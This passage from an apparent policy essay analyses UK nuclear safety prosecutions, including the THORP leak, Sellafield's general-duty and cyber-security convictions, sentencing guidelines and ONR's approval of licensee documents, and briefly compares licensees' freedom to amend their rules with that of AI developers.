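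The Independent and *Nuclear firm fined for safety lapses*, on the BBC's teletext service Ceefax, both report that all four Wylfa charges were brought under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, and neither mentions a licence condition. This is slightly uncertain evidence, because in 1995 the 1974 Act treated the licensing sections of the Nuclear Installations Act as part of its own scheme, so a reporter could have described a licence offence as a charge under the 1974 Act. But reports of BNFL's two convictions in the same decade refer plainly to breaches of licence conditions. The Wylfa charges therefore probably all rested on general duties, which require an employer to protect people so far as is reasonably practicable, whatever its own documents say. For that reason, the count here excludes Wylfa.

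(Magistrates had already fined Nuclear Electric £34,000 in March 1994 over the same incident, because staff had vented radioactive gas from the damaged reactor. HM Inspectorate of Pollution brought that case under the Radioactive Substances Act, so it wasn't about the site licence either.)

### The THORP leak

The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) at Sellafield dissolved spent reactor fuel in nitric acid to recover the uranium and plutonium. The acid passed through a tank that hung from supports so that staff could weigh its contents. Stirring the liquid made the tank sway, and after a change in operation in about 1997 it swayed more than the pipework could withstand. A pipe cracked from fatigue and eventually broke. By the time the licensee, British Nuclear Group Sellafield, discovered the leak in April 2005, about 83,000 litres had collected on the floor of the sealed cell below.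 The liquid contained about 22 tonnes of nuclear fuel, mostly uranium but including about 160 kg of plutonium.

The steel-lined cell contained the entire leak, and nobody was hurt. The offences mainly concerned the delay in detecting it. The plant's safety case assumed that staff would detect a leak of this kind within a few days, but this one began before 28 August 2004 and went on for about eight months.

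Staff had two ways of detecting a leak. The first was a gauge that measured the depth of liquid in a sump in the cell floor. It needed a little acid in the sump to work, and it gave a low alarm if there was too little and a high alarm if there was too much. The second was chemical testing of samples from the sump, which the plant's own arrangements required staff to take every three months and after any high alarm. A sample should have contained only dilute acid, so any uranium in it would point to a leak.

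Livens and Bodel report in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector* that the gauge had been in low alarm for 85% of its operating time since 2000. Its float had stuck, and the gauge still did not show a high level when 83,000 litres lay in the cell. Staff later found that tapping the tube could make it read correctly. The maintenance instructions had never included checking the float. Supervisors routinely left the gauge in low alarm, partly because the safety case treated only a high alarm as significant, and partly because the control screens showed so many alarms that new ones pushed old ones out of sight.

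The sampling had also gone badly. Nuclear Engineering International, summarising HSE's investigation, describes a sampling team that asked for samples on schedule and reported each time it got no liquid, while the staff running the plant mostly did nothing about it. The problem may have dated back to 1995. About five routine samples fell due between mid-November 2003 and April 2005, but the team obtained only one, on 28 August 2004. It contained 50 grams of uranium per litre. Two samples from another sump in the cell, in November 2004 and February 2005, also contained uranium. Nobody acted on any of these results.

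The plant's accounts of nuclear material eventually revealed the leak. The company kept these accounts to meet Britain's commitments on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, not to detect leaks.

British Nuclear Group pleaded guilty to three charges of breaching the site licence. HSE's summary of the charges, as reported in Nuclear Monitor (2006), doesn't give condition numbers, but its wording matches three of the standard conditions closely enough to leave little doubt about which ones were meant. The last column of the table gives the facts that most probably supported each charge.

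| Charge, as HSE summarised it | Matching condition | Likely factual basis |
|---|---|---|
| Failing to make and comply with written instructions | LC 24, operating instructions | Staff missed samples, ignored the results that showed uranium and did not follow the alarm response instructions |
| Failing to ensure that safety systems are in good working order | LC 27, safety mechanisms | The sump gauge had been unreliable for years |
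| Failing to ensure that radioactive material is contained and that leaks are detected and reported | LC 34, leaks and escapes | The liquor escaped from the pipe and lay undetected for about eight months |

Only the LC 24 charge depended on what British Nuclear Group had written. The other two rested on duties imposed directly by the licence conditions, and would have stood even if the company had written nothing. None of the three charges appears to have used the formula "make and implement adequate arrangements".

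The LC 24 charge covered both writing poor instructions and not following good ones. HSE criticised the scope and content of the company's instructions as well as the way staff carried them out, and recommended that the company write adequate instructions for taking the sump samples and responding to the results. Because the charge covered both failures, the court didn't have to decide how much each had contributed to the problem.

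The Whitehaven magistrates could fine the company no more than £15,000, so they sent the case to Carlisle Crown Court for sentence (The Irish Times, *Sellafield faces stiff penalties for safety breach*). The limit was presumably £5,000 for each charge, the same as in 1995. On 16 October 2006 Mr Justice Openshaw said the right fine was £750,000, but he cut it by a third, to £500,000, because the company had pleaded guilty. He also awarded HSE £67,959 in costs.

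The judge condemned "cumulative failures" and a "worker culture of tolerating alarms", and said that the company should probably have found the leak within days. He also said that it "did not have a good safety record", according to the Birmingham Post. The phrase "worker culture" is a little unfair, because HSE's report, as quoted in Human Factors 101's *THORP (Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant)*, found that supervisors had condoned the standing alarms and that a lack of management oversight was one of the main reasons the leak lasted so long. A smaller leak at the plant in 1998 had led to 28 internal recommendations, most of them about sumps, samples and gauges, but the company kept no formal record of its progress in carrying them out.

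In both the THORP and Windscale leaks, radioactive liquor ran into a sump, and staff had not followed the instructions that should have revealed or removed it. The Windscale leak was arguably worse in one respect, because the liquor got into the ground. Most of HSE's reasons for not prosecuting in 1980 could also have applied in 2005, because British Nuclear Group responded well once it knew about the leak, and the cell protected people as its designers intended. The clearest difference is that THORP was a modern flagship plant in daily use, but the regulator had also become more willing to prosecute.

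The fine was a small part of what the leak cost. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body that owned the site, imposed a separate £2 million penalty on the company, according to the Irish Examiner's *Sellafield owners fined for leak*. The plant stayed shut until at least January 2007, when the inspectorate consented to its restart. Estimates of the total cost ranged from £50 million to hundreds of millions, according to Nuclear Monitor. If those figures are even roughly right, a licensee thinking only about money would worry far more about a shutdown than about prosecution.

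### Prosecutions since 2006

The THORP case appears to be the last prosecution for breaching a licence condition. Regulators have prosecuted nuclear operators many times since, but under other laws.

Environmental law accounts for two of the larger cases. At Bradwell power station in Essex, a holding tank leaked radioactive liquid for about 14 years before Magnox Electric found and reported the leak in 2004. The nuclear inspectorate decided to take no action, and the Environment Agency prosecuted instead, according to World Nuclear News' *Big fine for waste leaks*. In 2013 Carlisle Crown Court fined Sellafield Limited £700,000 for sending four bags of radioactive waste to an ordinary landfill site, after staff began using a wrongly configured monitor. ONR helped bring the case, but none of the seven charges listed in ONR's *Sellafield Limited pleads guilty to nuclear regulators' charges*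 (2013) concerned the nuclear site licence. They concerned environmental permits, the law on radioactive substances, and the rules on carrying dangerous goods.

One of the landfill charges nevertheless closely resembles the "make and implement" formula. It alleged that Sellafield failed "to have and comply with appropriate criteria" for bringing monitoring equipment into service. Sellafield also pleaded guilty to this charge.

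Most of the other cases rest on the Health and Safety at Work Act, and many concern accidents that could have happened at any factory, for which a charge under the licence would have been a strange choice. AWE paid £1 million in 2018 after an electrical accident at Aldermaston, in a case brought under section 2(1), the general duty to employees (ONR, 2018). Sellafield paid £320,000 under the same section after an electrical worker suffered burns. ONR's *Sellafield Ltd pleads guilty following electrical safety incident* (2020) stresses that no nuclear material was present. Sellafield also paid £400,000 in 2023 for a fall from a scaffolding ladder.

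Other cases involved nuclear material. In 2019 Sellafield admitted breaching section 2 after a worker received an internal dose of plutonium from a corroded probe, Energy Voice reported. In November 2026 magistrates fined Urenco ChemPlants £50,000 and its contractor Babcock Critical Services £90,000. A container of uranium oxide weighing at least 11 tonnes had fallen from a forklift truck at Capenhurst in Cheshire and spilled at least 3.3 kg of powder. ONR's head of safety regulation for such sites said it was "down to luck rather than good safety management" that nobody was harmed (Phillips and Horsburgh, 2026, *Firms fined after radioactive spill at nuclear site*). Both companies had pleaded guilty to failing to protect their employees. That charge probably appeals to prosecutors partly because it applies to any employer, including a contractor such as Babcock. The 2024 computer security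 case against Sellafield was about the company's failure to follow its own plan, but it was brought under security regulations, not the licence.

Licensees have also continued to breach their conditions. When an old waste silo at Sellafield began leaking into the ground again, ONR investigated and found shortfalls in compliance with LC 34, almost certainly the condition behind one of the THORP charges. ONR sent the company an enforcement letter but did not prosecute (ONR, 2023).

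The table lists the known licence-condition prosecutions.

| Sentence | Defendant | What went wrong | Plea | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1989 | South of Scotland Electricity Board | Closed fuel valves on emergency diesel generators | Not reported | £1,500 |
| 1989 | Central Electricity Generating Board | Not reported | Guilty | Not reported |
| 1989 (probably a licence case) | BNFL | Fuel moved without working instruments or alarm | Not reported | £1,000 |
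| February 1993 | BNFL | Interlock overridden | Guilty | £6,000 |
| July 1995 | BNFL | Dry fuel flask moved despite an alarm | Guilty | £15,000 |
| October 2006 | British Nuclear Group Sellafield | THORP leak undetected for about eight months | Guilty | £500,000 |

The list may not be complete. In 1993 Wilkie counted six cases that the inspectorate had brought up to then, but did not name them all. Even if all six concerned licence conditions, the total would be no more than about ten, unless later cases went unreported. Licensing began around 1960, so courts have heard, on average, at most one such case every six or seven years.

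### What the guilty pleas leave undecided

A company that pleads guilty admits every element of the offence, so the court goes straight to the sentence, though the two sides may still argue about how serious the breach was. In the Wylfa case, Nuclear Electric admitted all four charges. The Independent's *Was safety culture sacrificed for gain?* nevertheless said the company "fought every inch of the way", and described this as a break with the industry's tradition of not contesting the inspectorate's charges. The two sides disagreed about danger and motive, and the judge didn't have to interpret the law to settle that dispute.

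Pleading guilty usually makes sense for a licensee, and it saved British Nuclear Group £250,000. The evidence tends to come from the licensee's own records, and having taken reasonable care is not a defence. The licensee will also need the regulator's consent for many things in the years after the trial, as British Nuclear Group did when it wanted to restart THORP. An acquittal is also worth less if the company has had to spend days in open court explaining a failing such as an ignored alarm.

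As a result, no court has decided the hardest questions about the offence in a reported case: whether one lapse means that a licensee has failed to "implement" its arrangements, how far below good practice a document must fall before it is inadequate, and whether a company commits an offence by breaking a rule stricter than safety required. Mr Justice Openshaw's sentencing remarks in the THORP case are useful evidence of how seriously a judge regards these breaches, but nobody disputed guilt in that case, and the remarks don't bind other courts on what the conditions mean.

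Appeals have added little to the law on licence conditions. In the landfill case, Sellafield argued only that its £700,000 fine was too high. The Court of Appeal's judgment, *R v Sellafield Limited* (2014), explains how to fine companies with a turnover above £1 billion and requires courts to examine their structure and profits closely. This could well raise the fine in a future licence-condition case, so the £500,000 fine in the THORP case is a poor guide to what a large licensee would pay now.

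Operators do sometimes contest charges brought under other laws. In the Bradwell case, Nuclear Engineering International reported that Magnox Electric admitted two offences of failing to maintain plant but contested three of failing to inspect the leaking tank. A jury convicted it of all three. The Court of Appeal's decision in *R. v Atlantic Recycling Ltd* (2024) is more useful on the law, though it comes from outside the nuclear industry. A waste company in Cardiff held an environmental permit with a condition that referred to a written fire prevention plan. One issue was whether the company could comply with the condition by following the official guidance on such plans instead of the plan. According to the New Law Journal's *Law digests* (2024), the company pleaded guilty only after the trial judge had ruled on the legal points, and the Court of Appeal then refused it permission to appeal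 against its conviction.

A prosecutor could cite that case against a licensee that broke its own procedure but argued that it had still met ONR's guidance. The comparison isn't exact, because a fire plan under a waste permit is a single document for a single purpose, unlike a licensee's arrangements. The case is closest to LC 24 and LC 28(6), and would help a prosecutor less under the "make and implement" conditions.

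The pleas also reflect which cases the regulator chose to bring. In every case whose facts are on record, a physical safeguard was missing or not working: the diesel generators had no open fuel supply, the interlock was overridden, the flask was dry, and the sump gauge was stuck. These defendants had little to gain by arguing about what their own procedures meant. A licensee with a sound plant and faults only in its paperwork would have a much better reason to go to trial, but there is no record of such a licensee being prosecuted.

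## Convictions where following the company's own rules was no defence

Most recent prosecutions of nuclear operators have rested on the general duties in the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. A company's own rules don't determine whether it has breached these duties, so it can be guilty even if its staff followed all of them. In the clearest example, a court fined Sellafield Limited £380,000 in 2019 over an injury to a worker who had been following the company's system of work.

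### What the general duties require

Section 2(1) of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare of its employees at work "so far as is reasonably practicable". This includes providing safe plant and safe "systems of work" (section 2(2)). Section 3 creates a similar duty to people who aren't its employees, such as contractors' staff and neighbours, if the employer's work could put them at risk.

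The usual test of what is reasonably practicable comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). An employer must weigh the risk against the cost, time and trouble of a precaution, and may leave the precaution out only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

Under section 40, the accused has to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more than it did. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a case about a worker who died when his dumper truck overturned, the House of Lords held that the prosecution first needs to prove only that the employer left somebody exposed to a real risk. The prosecution doesn't have to identify the precaution that the employer should have taken.

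This is an unusual burden for a criminal defendant, and within months of the Act an MP asked the government to reverse it. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying defendants would already have considered what was practicable as part of their statutory duty (Hansard, 1975). The Court of Appeal upheld section 40 in *R v Davies* (2002), partly for the similar reason that employers know their own workplaces best, and partly because nobody could go to prison for the offence. The second reason is weaker now that Parliament has introduced prison terms for individuals, but it still holds for companies.

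A charge of breaking the company's own instructions works quite differently, as this comparison with licence condition (LC) 24(1) shows.

| Situation | Charge under LC 24(1) | Charge under the general duties |
|---|---|---|
| Staff followed every instruction, but the method was dangerous | No offence, though the company may have breached LC 24(2) by writing poor instructions | Offence, unless the company proves it could not reasonably have done more |
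| Staff skipped a step, and nobody was at risk | Offence, if the operation may affect safety | Probably no offence |
| Staff skipped a step despite good training and supervision, and somebody was at risk | Offence | The company may have a defence |

The missing signature on the alarm form belongs in the second row of the table. The alarm worked, so a prosecutor relying on the general duties would struggle to show that the engineer's absence put anyone at risk. HSE rejected a charge under the 1974 Act over the Windscale leak for a similar reason.

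The third row reflects *R v Nelson Group Services* (1998), in which a gas fitter's careless work endangered a householder. The Court of Appeal held that one employee's mistake does not rule out the defence if the company had done everything reasonable to train, instruct and supervise its staff. Good written rules can therefore help a company under the general duties, provided it also makes a serious effort to get people to follow them.

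### The corroded probe at Sellafield

On 5 February 2017 the Sellafield worker was cleaning an alarm system probe in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet with gloves fixed into its wall so that people can handle radioactive material inside. ONR describes this cleaning as a difficult operation. The probe had corroded and become sharp, and it went through the glove and into his hand. He took in about eight times the amount of plutonium that the law allows a nuclear worker in a year.

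ONR's investigation found that the man had been following his employer's system of work, which was itself at fault. Paul Smith, an ONR superintending inspector, said Sellafield had failed to assess properly the risk from sharp objects in gloveboxes, and that routine replacement of the probe could have prevented the accident. The company introduced routine replacement immediately afterwards. It pleaded guilty under section 2(1), and Carlisle Crown Court also ordered it to pay costs of £96,753.

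A charge under LC 24(1) would presumably have failed, because the worker did the job as instructed. (A "system of work" can include habits as well as documents, but this job almost certainly had written instructions, since LC 24 requires them.) ONR could have argued instead that the instructions left out something necessary, or that the maintenance arrangements were inadequate under LC 28 because they allowed a probe to corrode. Both arguments seem strong, but ONR would have had to prove one of them beyond reasonable doubt.

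Under section 2, the wound itself was good evidence of a risk, and Sellafield would then have had to prove that it could not reasonably have done more. That would have been very hard, because it started replacing the probes straight after the accident. An employer could object that most precautions look obvious once somebody has been hurt, and the courts allow for this to some extent. In *R v HTM* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that an employer can use evidence about what was foreseeable to show that it took all reasonable steps. Such evidence would probably not have helped Sellafield, because it is easy to foresee that corroded metal may cut a glove.

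Mina Golshan, then ONR's director for Sellafield, said the case did not point to any broader concern about how the site controlled its hazards.

Weak written rules protect a company only from some charges. Suppose that one company's maintenance schedule requires a new probe every year and another's doesn't mention probes. Both leave a probe in place for three years, and both have the same accident. The first company has plainly breached LC 28(6), because it missed an interval in its own schedule. The second kept to its schedule, but it is just as open to a charge under section 2. Its only advantage there is that the prosecution can't use its schedule to prove that yearly replacement was practicable.

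The general duties have less effect on a weak rule that has not yet put anyone in danger. An offence can occur without anyone being injured, but the prosecution has to show a risk to people, and in practice an accident or near miss usually reveals that risk.

### ONR's other general-duty convictions

ONR has obtained several more convictions under sections 2 and 3 since 2018. All the companies in this table pleaded guilty. The dates are those of the accidents, and the sentences came later.

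| Accident | Company | What happened | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | AWE | An electrical accident injured an employee | £1,000,000 |
| June 2019 | AWE | An electrical flashover narrowly missed a contractor | £660,000 |
| April 2020 | Sellafield | A worker on high-voltage equipment suffered 15–20% burns | £320,000 |
| October 2021 | Sellafield | A fitter fell about ten feet from a scaffolding ladder | £400,000 |
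| April 2023 | Devonport Royal Dockyard | A contractor's scaffolder fell 15 feet through an uncovered hole in a ship's tank | £750,000 |
| April 2023 | Kaefer, the scaffolder's employer | The same fall | £146,660 |
| February 2024 | Urenco ChemPlants | A container of uranium oxide fell from a forklift truck and split | £50,000 |
| February 2024 | Babcock Critical Services | The same spill | £90,000 |

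Many of these accidents resulted from poor or missing arrangements. In ONR's *AWE fined £1 million at sentencing hearing*, a deputy chief inspector says the first accident would not have happened if the right procedures had been in place. He says almost the same about AWE's later near miss in ONR's *AWE pleads guilty to Health and Safety offence*. ONR blamed the burns at Sellafield on inadequate training and a lack of supervision.

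The ladder case, in which a fitter fell and fractured his vertebrae, was mainly about planning. Two workers in bulky protective clothing had to climb through pipework to reach a leaking pipe in a chamber slippery with acid. According to ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined after worker scaffolding ladder fall*, the company kept changing the repair method without suitably considering the risks, and had not properly considered how anyone would carry a 20 kg clamp up and down the ladder.

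The scaffolder who fell at Devonport in 2023 spent two months in hospital. The company had received a warning in January 2021, when a Kaefer contractor fell into the same hole but managed to stop himself. A report on that incident suggested how to prevent another, but nobody acted on it, according to ONR's *Devonport Royal Dockyard Limited and Kaefer Limited fined after scaffolder ship fall*.

The Capenhurst spill began when a forklift driver mistakenly tilted the forks forward instead of lowering them, and the container slid off and hit a guard rail (King, 2026, *Companies fined after radioactive uranium powder spill at nuclear site*). The companies would have found it difficult to blame one man's error, along the lines of the *Nelson* case, because ONR found "basic failings at both companies", according to a message that Birkby (2026) reprints in *Company planning to bring Japanese Nuclear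 Waste to Workington Prosecuted*. The magistrates also heard that staff were not properly equipped to deal with such an incident, according to Phillips and Horsburgh.

### How courts set the fines

Since 1 February 2016, courts in England and Wales have sentenced these offences under the Sentencing Council's guideline, *Health and Safety Offences, Corporate Manslaughter and Food Safety and Hygiene Offences* (2015). The court first places the company's culpability at one of four levels, from low to very high. It then combines the seriousness of the injury the company risked with its likelihood to give a harm category from 1, the worst, to 4. The court may raise the category, or the fine within it, if the breach exposed several people to the risk or was a significant cause of actual harm.

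The company's turnover then determines which table of fines applies. For a "large" organisation, with a turnover of £50 million or more, medium culpability and harm category 3 give a starting point of £300,000 and a range of £130,000 to £750,000. The court adjusts the figure for matters such as past convictions, cost-cutting and co-operation. It also checks that the fine is big enough to have a real economic impact, and reduces it for a guilty plea. If the turnover "very greatly exceeds" £50 million, the court may set a fine above the range.

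The Sellafield ladder case and the Devonport case show how much discretion this leaves. The judges put all three companies at the upper end of medium culpability and in harm category 3. They classed Sellafield and Devonport as very large organisations and Kaefer as a large one. If each fine was cut by the usual one-third for an early guilty plea, the original figures would have been about £600,000 for Sellafield, £1,125,000 for Devonport and £220,000 for Kaefer. Kaefer's would then have been below the normal starting point and Devonport's well above the top of the range.

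Some of the gap between the Sellafield and Devonport fines is probably justified. Devonport admitted two offences and had ignored a warning. The guideline lists failing to act on an earlier incident as an example of high culpability, so Devonport's medium rating was quite lenient. Sellafield is publicly owned, and the guideline allows a substantial reduction where a fine would significantly affect a public body's services, though ONR's account of the case doesn't mention a reduction.

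Inconsistency between judges may explain some of the gap. The British Safety Council's *Updated sentencing guidelines could see fines 'significantly increase'* quotes the law firm Eversheds Sutherland as complaining that judges differ considerably over which companies count as very large. Amendments in force since June 2025 make it clearer that judges must consider fines outside the sentencing ranges for such companies, which could raise fines for the biggest licensees.

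Under the guideline, the company with no rule about probes could be fined more than the company that broke its own rule, if replacing probes every year were standard practice in the industry. The guideline lists failing to put recognised industry standards in place as an example of high culpability, and having systems but not sufficiently following them as an example of medium culpability. For a large organisation in harm category 3, the starting point for the fine is £540,000 at high culpability and £300,000 at medium.

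The sentencing guideline for health and safety offences applies to breaches of the general duties and of health and safety regulations. It does not cover breaches of licence conditions, which are offences under the Nuclear Installations Act. However, under the Sentencing Council's general guideline, courts should consider guidelines for similar offences when an offence has none of its own, so a judge would probably use the health and safety guideline.

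The sentencing guideline would be hard to apply to a breach that put nobody at risk. If a court treated the missing signature as a minor and isolated failing with a low likelihood of harm, the starting point for a large company's fine would be £10,000 or £35,000, depending on how serious an injury was possible. Both figures are very small compared with the cost of running a nuclear site, though a very large licensee might pay more.

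### Why prosecutors may prefer the general duties

One explanation, supported by ONR's own documents, is that many of these cases were ordinary industrial accidents. ONR called both AWE incidents and the Devonport fall "conventional" health and safety matters. HMS Bulwark, the ship at Devonport, had no nuclear components, and ONR took the case only because the ship was inside the boundary of a licensed site. Under its enforcement guidance, ONR aims to make decisions comparable to HSE's in conventional matters. HSE would normally charge an employer under the general duties after such an accident, which probably explains why ONR does the same.

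ONR may have chosen the Capenhurst charges because neither defendant holds the site licence, which belongs to Urenco UK. ONR's *Urenco ChemPlants Ltd. and Babcock Critical Services Ltd. to be prosecuted* (2026) describes one defendant as a tenant on the site and the other as a contractor. ONR charged both under section 2(1), according to its *Prosecution of Babcock Critical Services Limited and Urenco ChemPlants Limited* (2026). The link between the defendants' status and the choice of charge is an inference. ONR could still have tried a licence charge under section 4(10), but section 2 was simpler.

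Neither explanation fits the plutonium case, where the hazard was nuclear, the defendant held the licence, and at least two licence conditions looked relevant. The reversed burden of proof is the most plausible reason for the choice of charge, but this is only an inference, because ONR didn't explain the choice when it announced the sentence.

The sentencing guideline may also affect which law ONR uses, because it makes the likely fine easier to predict. ONR's guidance for the official who approves prosecutions, *The Role of the Approval Officer in Enforcement Decisions* (2024), has a section on the guideline. This is evidence that ONR considers sentences before it prosecutes, but not that they affect which law it uses.

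Prosecutors might also want to avoid a trial about what the licence conditions mean. This is the weakest of the explanations, because nuclear defendants have usually pleaded guilty whatever the charge. Charging under ordinary safety law does not guarantee a guilty plea either. Three companies, including the licensee, deny charges under construction safety regulations over a worker's death at the Hinkley Point C building site in November 2022. Their trial is set for January 2028, according to ONR's *Trial date set for Hinkley Point C fatality prosecution* (2026). Two of them also deny charges over an earlier injury there, with a trial due in October 2027, according to ONR's *New charges added in rebar mesh wall incident at Hinkley Point C* (2026).

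Licence conditions and other health and safety law overlap more for nuclear hazards than for ladders and forklifts. An older version of ONR's enforcement policy statement says that procedures which comply with the licence conditions are likely to satisfy other health and safety law on nuclear hazards too. A licensee could quote that in its defence, especially if an inspector had read the procedure and raised no objection, but the defence would probably fail. The same statement says that ONR inspects only a sample of a licensee's arrangements, and the company would still have to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

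## When the regulator approves the company's text

Once ONR has formally approved a document, the licensee commits an offence if it alters the text without ONR's permission. A procedure's legal status does not change if an inspector merely reads it and raises no objection. For security plans, it is also an offence not to follow the approved text, and Sellafield Limited pleaded guilty to three such offences in 2024.

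### How approval works under the licence

In ONR's handbook, all 21 licence conditions that require adequate arrangements contain the same two paragraphs. The first requires the licensee to submit for approval "such part or parts of the aforesaid arrangements as ONR may specify". The second forbids any "alteration or amendment" to approved arrangements unless ONR approves the change. LC 23 has a version of these paragraphs for operating rules, and LC 28 has an extra version for the maintenance schedule.

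A licensee normally doesn't have to submit anything until ONR asks for it. The main exception is LC 13, under which the licensee can't form a nuclear safety committee until ONR has approved the committee's terms of reference.

In the alarm example, the company was free to delete the requirement for an engineer's signature. AI developers largely have the same freedom to amend their own safety frameworks. But if ONR had approved the test procedure as part of the company's LC 28 arrangements, deleting that requirement would itself be a contravention. Adding a third signature would be too, because the ban on changes covers improvements as well as cuts.

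Approval has less effect on the duty to follow the text. The two paragraphs only restrict changes to the text, so a company could still argue that one missing signature in ten years isn't a failure to "implement" the procedure. ONR is stricter in its licensing guide, which says licensees must act in accordance with approved arrangements, but the conditions contain no such general rule.

ONR's approval also does not prove that a licensee's arrangements are adequate. The licensee must have adequate arrangements whether or not ONR has approved them, and LC 1 allows ONR to revise or withdraw an approval at any time.

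LC 24 also has a gap, because it lets ONR approve the licensee's arrangements for preparing, reviewing and amending operating instructions, but not the instructions themselves. ONR can only require copies of the instructions and any later changes. The company therefore still largely controls the instructions that bind staff most tightly.

### What ONR approves in practice

ONR describes approval as a way to "freeze" arrangements. Its licensing guide gives four examples: the terms of reference of nuclear safety committees, operating rules, maintenance schedules, and where and how a site stores radioactive waste.

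ONR also approves emergency plans. Its *Approval of Hinkley Point B emergency plan revision 17* (2026) shows how much work changing an approved document can involve. Hinkley Point B is a closed power station in Somerset. After ONR approved the previous version of the plan in January 2025, EDF finished removing the fuel from both reactors and sent it all off site. That greatly reduced the danger, so EDF wanted to change its command structure, response teams and emergency equipment.

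EDF tested the new arrangements against a range of scenarios, had its internal assurance team review them, and asked ONR for approval in February 2026. ONR had approved similar changes at Hunterston B in Scotland in July 2025, so it concentrated on the differences between the two sites. It also watched EDF rehearse an emergency and checked that the Environment Agency had no objection. Until ONR approved the new plan, EDF had to keep the one it had written when there was still fuel on the site.

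The approved plan describes the basic principles of the emergency response. The detailed procedures are in a separate handbook, which is apparently not an approved document. EDF can therefore correct a procedure without asking ONR, but it needs ONR's approval to change the plan. The plan is the more general of the two documents, so a breach of it is probably harder to prove.

ONR does not approve most of a licensee's documents, and it has cut back on approvals in at least one important area. EDF used to need approval to change any operating rule that ONR had previously approved for its working reactors, however little the rule mattered to safety. ONR's *Review of regulation under Licence Condition 23* (2016) found this "unnecessarily onerous" for both sides. ONR decided to control changes only to the rules that matter most to safety, as it already did elsewhere in the industry. EDF must still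 obey the other rules under LC 23(3), but it can change them without ONR's approval.

ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023), its guide for inspectors on when to require permission, gives a broader reason. ONR considers that the six formal powers in the licence conditions, which include approval, can be inflexible and are often unnecessary for controlling what happens on a site. It often relies instead on "derived powers", which licensees give it in their own arrangements. For example, a company's arrangements for modifying plant might forbid staff to start the riskiest changes until ONR agrees.

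Derived powers have no statutory basis. If a licensee ignores one, ONR considers using its formal powers. The licensee may still have committed an offence. If its arrangements under LC 22 required it to wait for ONR and it went ahead, a prosecutor could argue that it had failed to implement them.

### Approved security plans

The *Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003* require the operator of a civil nuclear site to have an approved security plan in place at all times, and ONR will not license a new site without one.

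The operator writes the plan, which must describe the "standards, procedures and arrangements" that protect the site, its nuclear material, related equipment and software, and any sensitive nuclear information kept there. It must include details such as who guards the site and how many guards are normally present. ONR can approve the plan as submitted or require amendments first, so the final text may not be entirely the operator's own.

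Regulation 7 requires the operator to comply with the standards, procedures and arrangements in the approved plan. Failing to do so is an offence, with a maximum penalty in the Crown Court of two years in prison and an unlimited fine.

This duty removes most of the arguments a licensee has under the "make and implement" conditions. Regulation 7 doesn't contain the word "adequate", so an operator can't defend itself by showing that its security was good enough without the step it missed. It would also struggle to argue that a single lapse doesn't count, because the regulations refer to a failure to comply with "any of" the standards, procedures and arrangements. If a plan required two guards to sign a gate log every night, one missing signature would apparently be an offence. The regulations provide no general defence of reasonable care.

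They do give ONR a way to excuse trivial breaches. If ONR notifies the operator in writing that a matter is unlikely to harm security, that matter doesn't count as a failure to comply. An operator whose plan contains a pointless rule can therefore ask ONR to waive it, or propose an amendment. If the operator rewrites the plan without approval, the old text remains legally binding, and staff who follow the new version may put the operator in breach.

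If the operator fails to comply with its plan, it must also report the failure within 24 hours of learning of it, so in effect it has to report its own offences.

### The Sellafield case

In June 2024 Sellafield Limited pleaded guilty at Westminster Magistrates' Court to three charges of failing to comply with its approved security plan. This appears to have been the first prosecution under the 2003 regulations. The offences concerned its management of computer security between 2019 and 2023, and ONR's *Sellafield Ltd fined £332,500 for cyber security shortfalls* gives the details of each charge:

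- On or before 18 March 2023, the company failed to ensure adequate protection of sensitive nuclear information on its information technology network.
- On and before 19 March 2021, it failed to arrange annual health checks of its operational technology, the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment.
- On and before 1 March 2022, it failed to arrange annual health checks of its information technology.

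The plan required an authorised tester from Check, a government-backed scheme for security testing, to carry out both kinds of health check. Those two charges would have been simple to prove, because the prosecution needed only the approved plan and evidence that no authorised tester had done the check that year. It didn't have to show that the systems were insecure.

The charge about sensitive information was more open to argument, because "adequate protection" is a matter of judgement even when the phrase comes from an approved plan. Sellafield pleaded guilty, so the court didn't have to decide what the phrase required.

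There was plenty of evidence that security was poor. NucNet reported that the court heard 75% of the company's servers were vulnerable to attack. In April 2022 a subcontractor emailed himself 4,000 documents, 13 of them marked "official sensitive", and nothing flagged the transfer, the prosecution said, according to IENE's *UK Nuclear Waste Site Failed to Heed Warnings Over Cyber Risks*. The prosecution also said the company had let the problems continue despite significant interventions from ONR and guidance from its own IT provider.

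HSToday reported that Sellafield's lawyers told the court the company had cyber security systems but that these "were not sufficiently adhered to for a period". That may have helped in sentencing, but it would not have been a defence, because the offence was failing to follow the plan.

On 2 October 2024 the Chief Magistrate, Paul Goldspring, fined the company £332,500 and ordered it to pay £53,253.20 in costs. He put its culpability at the high end of medium, the same level as in the Sellafield ladder case and the Devonport case. According to The Record, he called the failings "serious" but noted that there was no evidence they had caused any harm. ONR likewise found no evidence that anyone had exploited the vulnerabilities, so it presumably did not count the subcontractor's email as exploitation. The network had failed to flag the transfer of 4,000 documents and might also have missed an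 intruder, which makes ONR's finding slightly less reassuring.

In 2023 an ONR inspector noted that a successful ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, could disrupt work to reduce the site's worst hazards. Returning to normal IT operations could have taken up to 18 months.

The magistrate attributed the shortcomings to "sector-wide difficulties recruiting suitably qualified staff". A shortage of specialists could well explain weak protection of the network, but it is a less convincing explanation for the missed health checks, which a company would normally hire an outside tester to do. It also doesn't explain why Sellafield, according to The Record, had assured ONR that it had carried out the annual checks. None of the three charges concerned those assurances or the duty to report failures within 24 hours.

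The fine took account of the guilty plea and of Sellafield's public funding. If the plea reduced the fine by about a third, it would otherwise have been a little under £500,000. Taxpayers in effect paid the fine, as they did the Wylfa fine in 1995. The conviction also led the Energy Secretary, Ed Miliband, to write to the head of the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority seeking assurance that the company was fixing its failings, according to Barlow (2024), in *Sellafield Ltd fined more than £330,000 for cybersecurity failings*.

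### The offshore duty to follow a safety case

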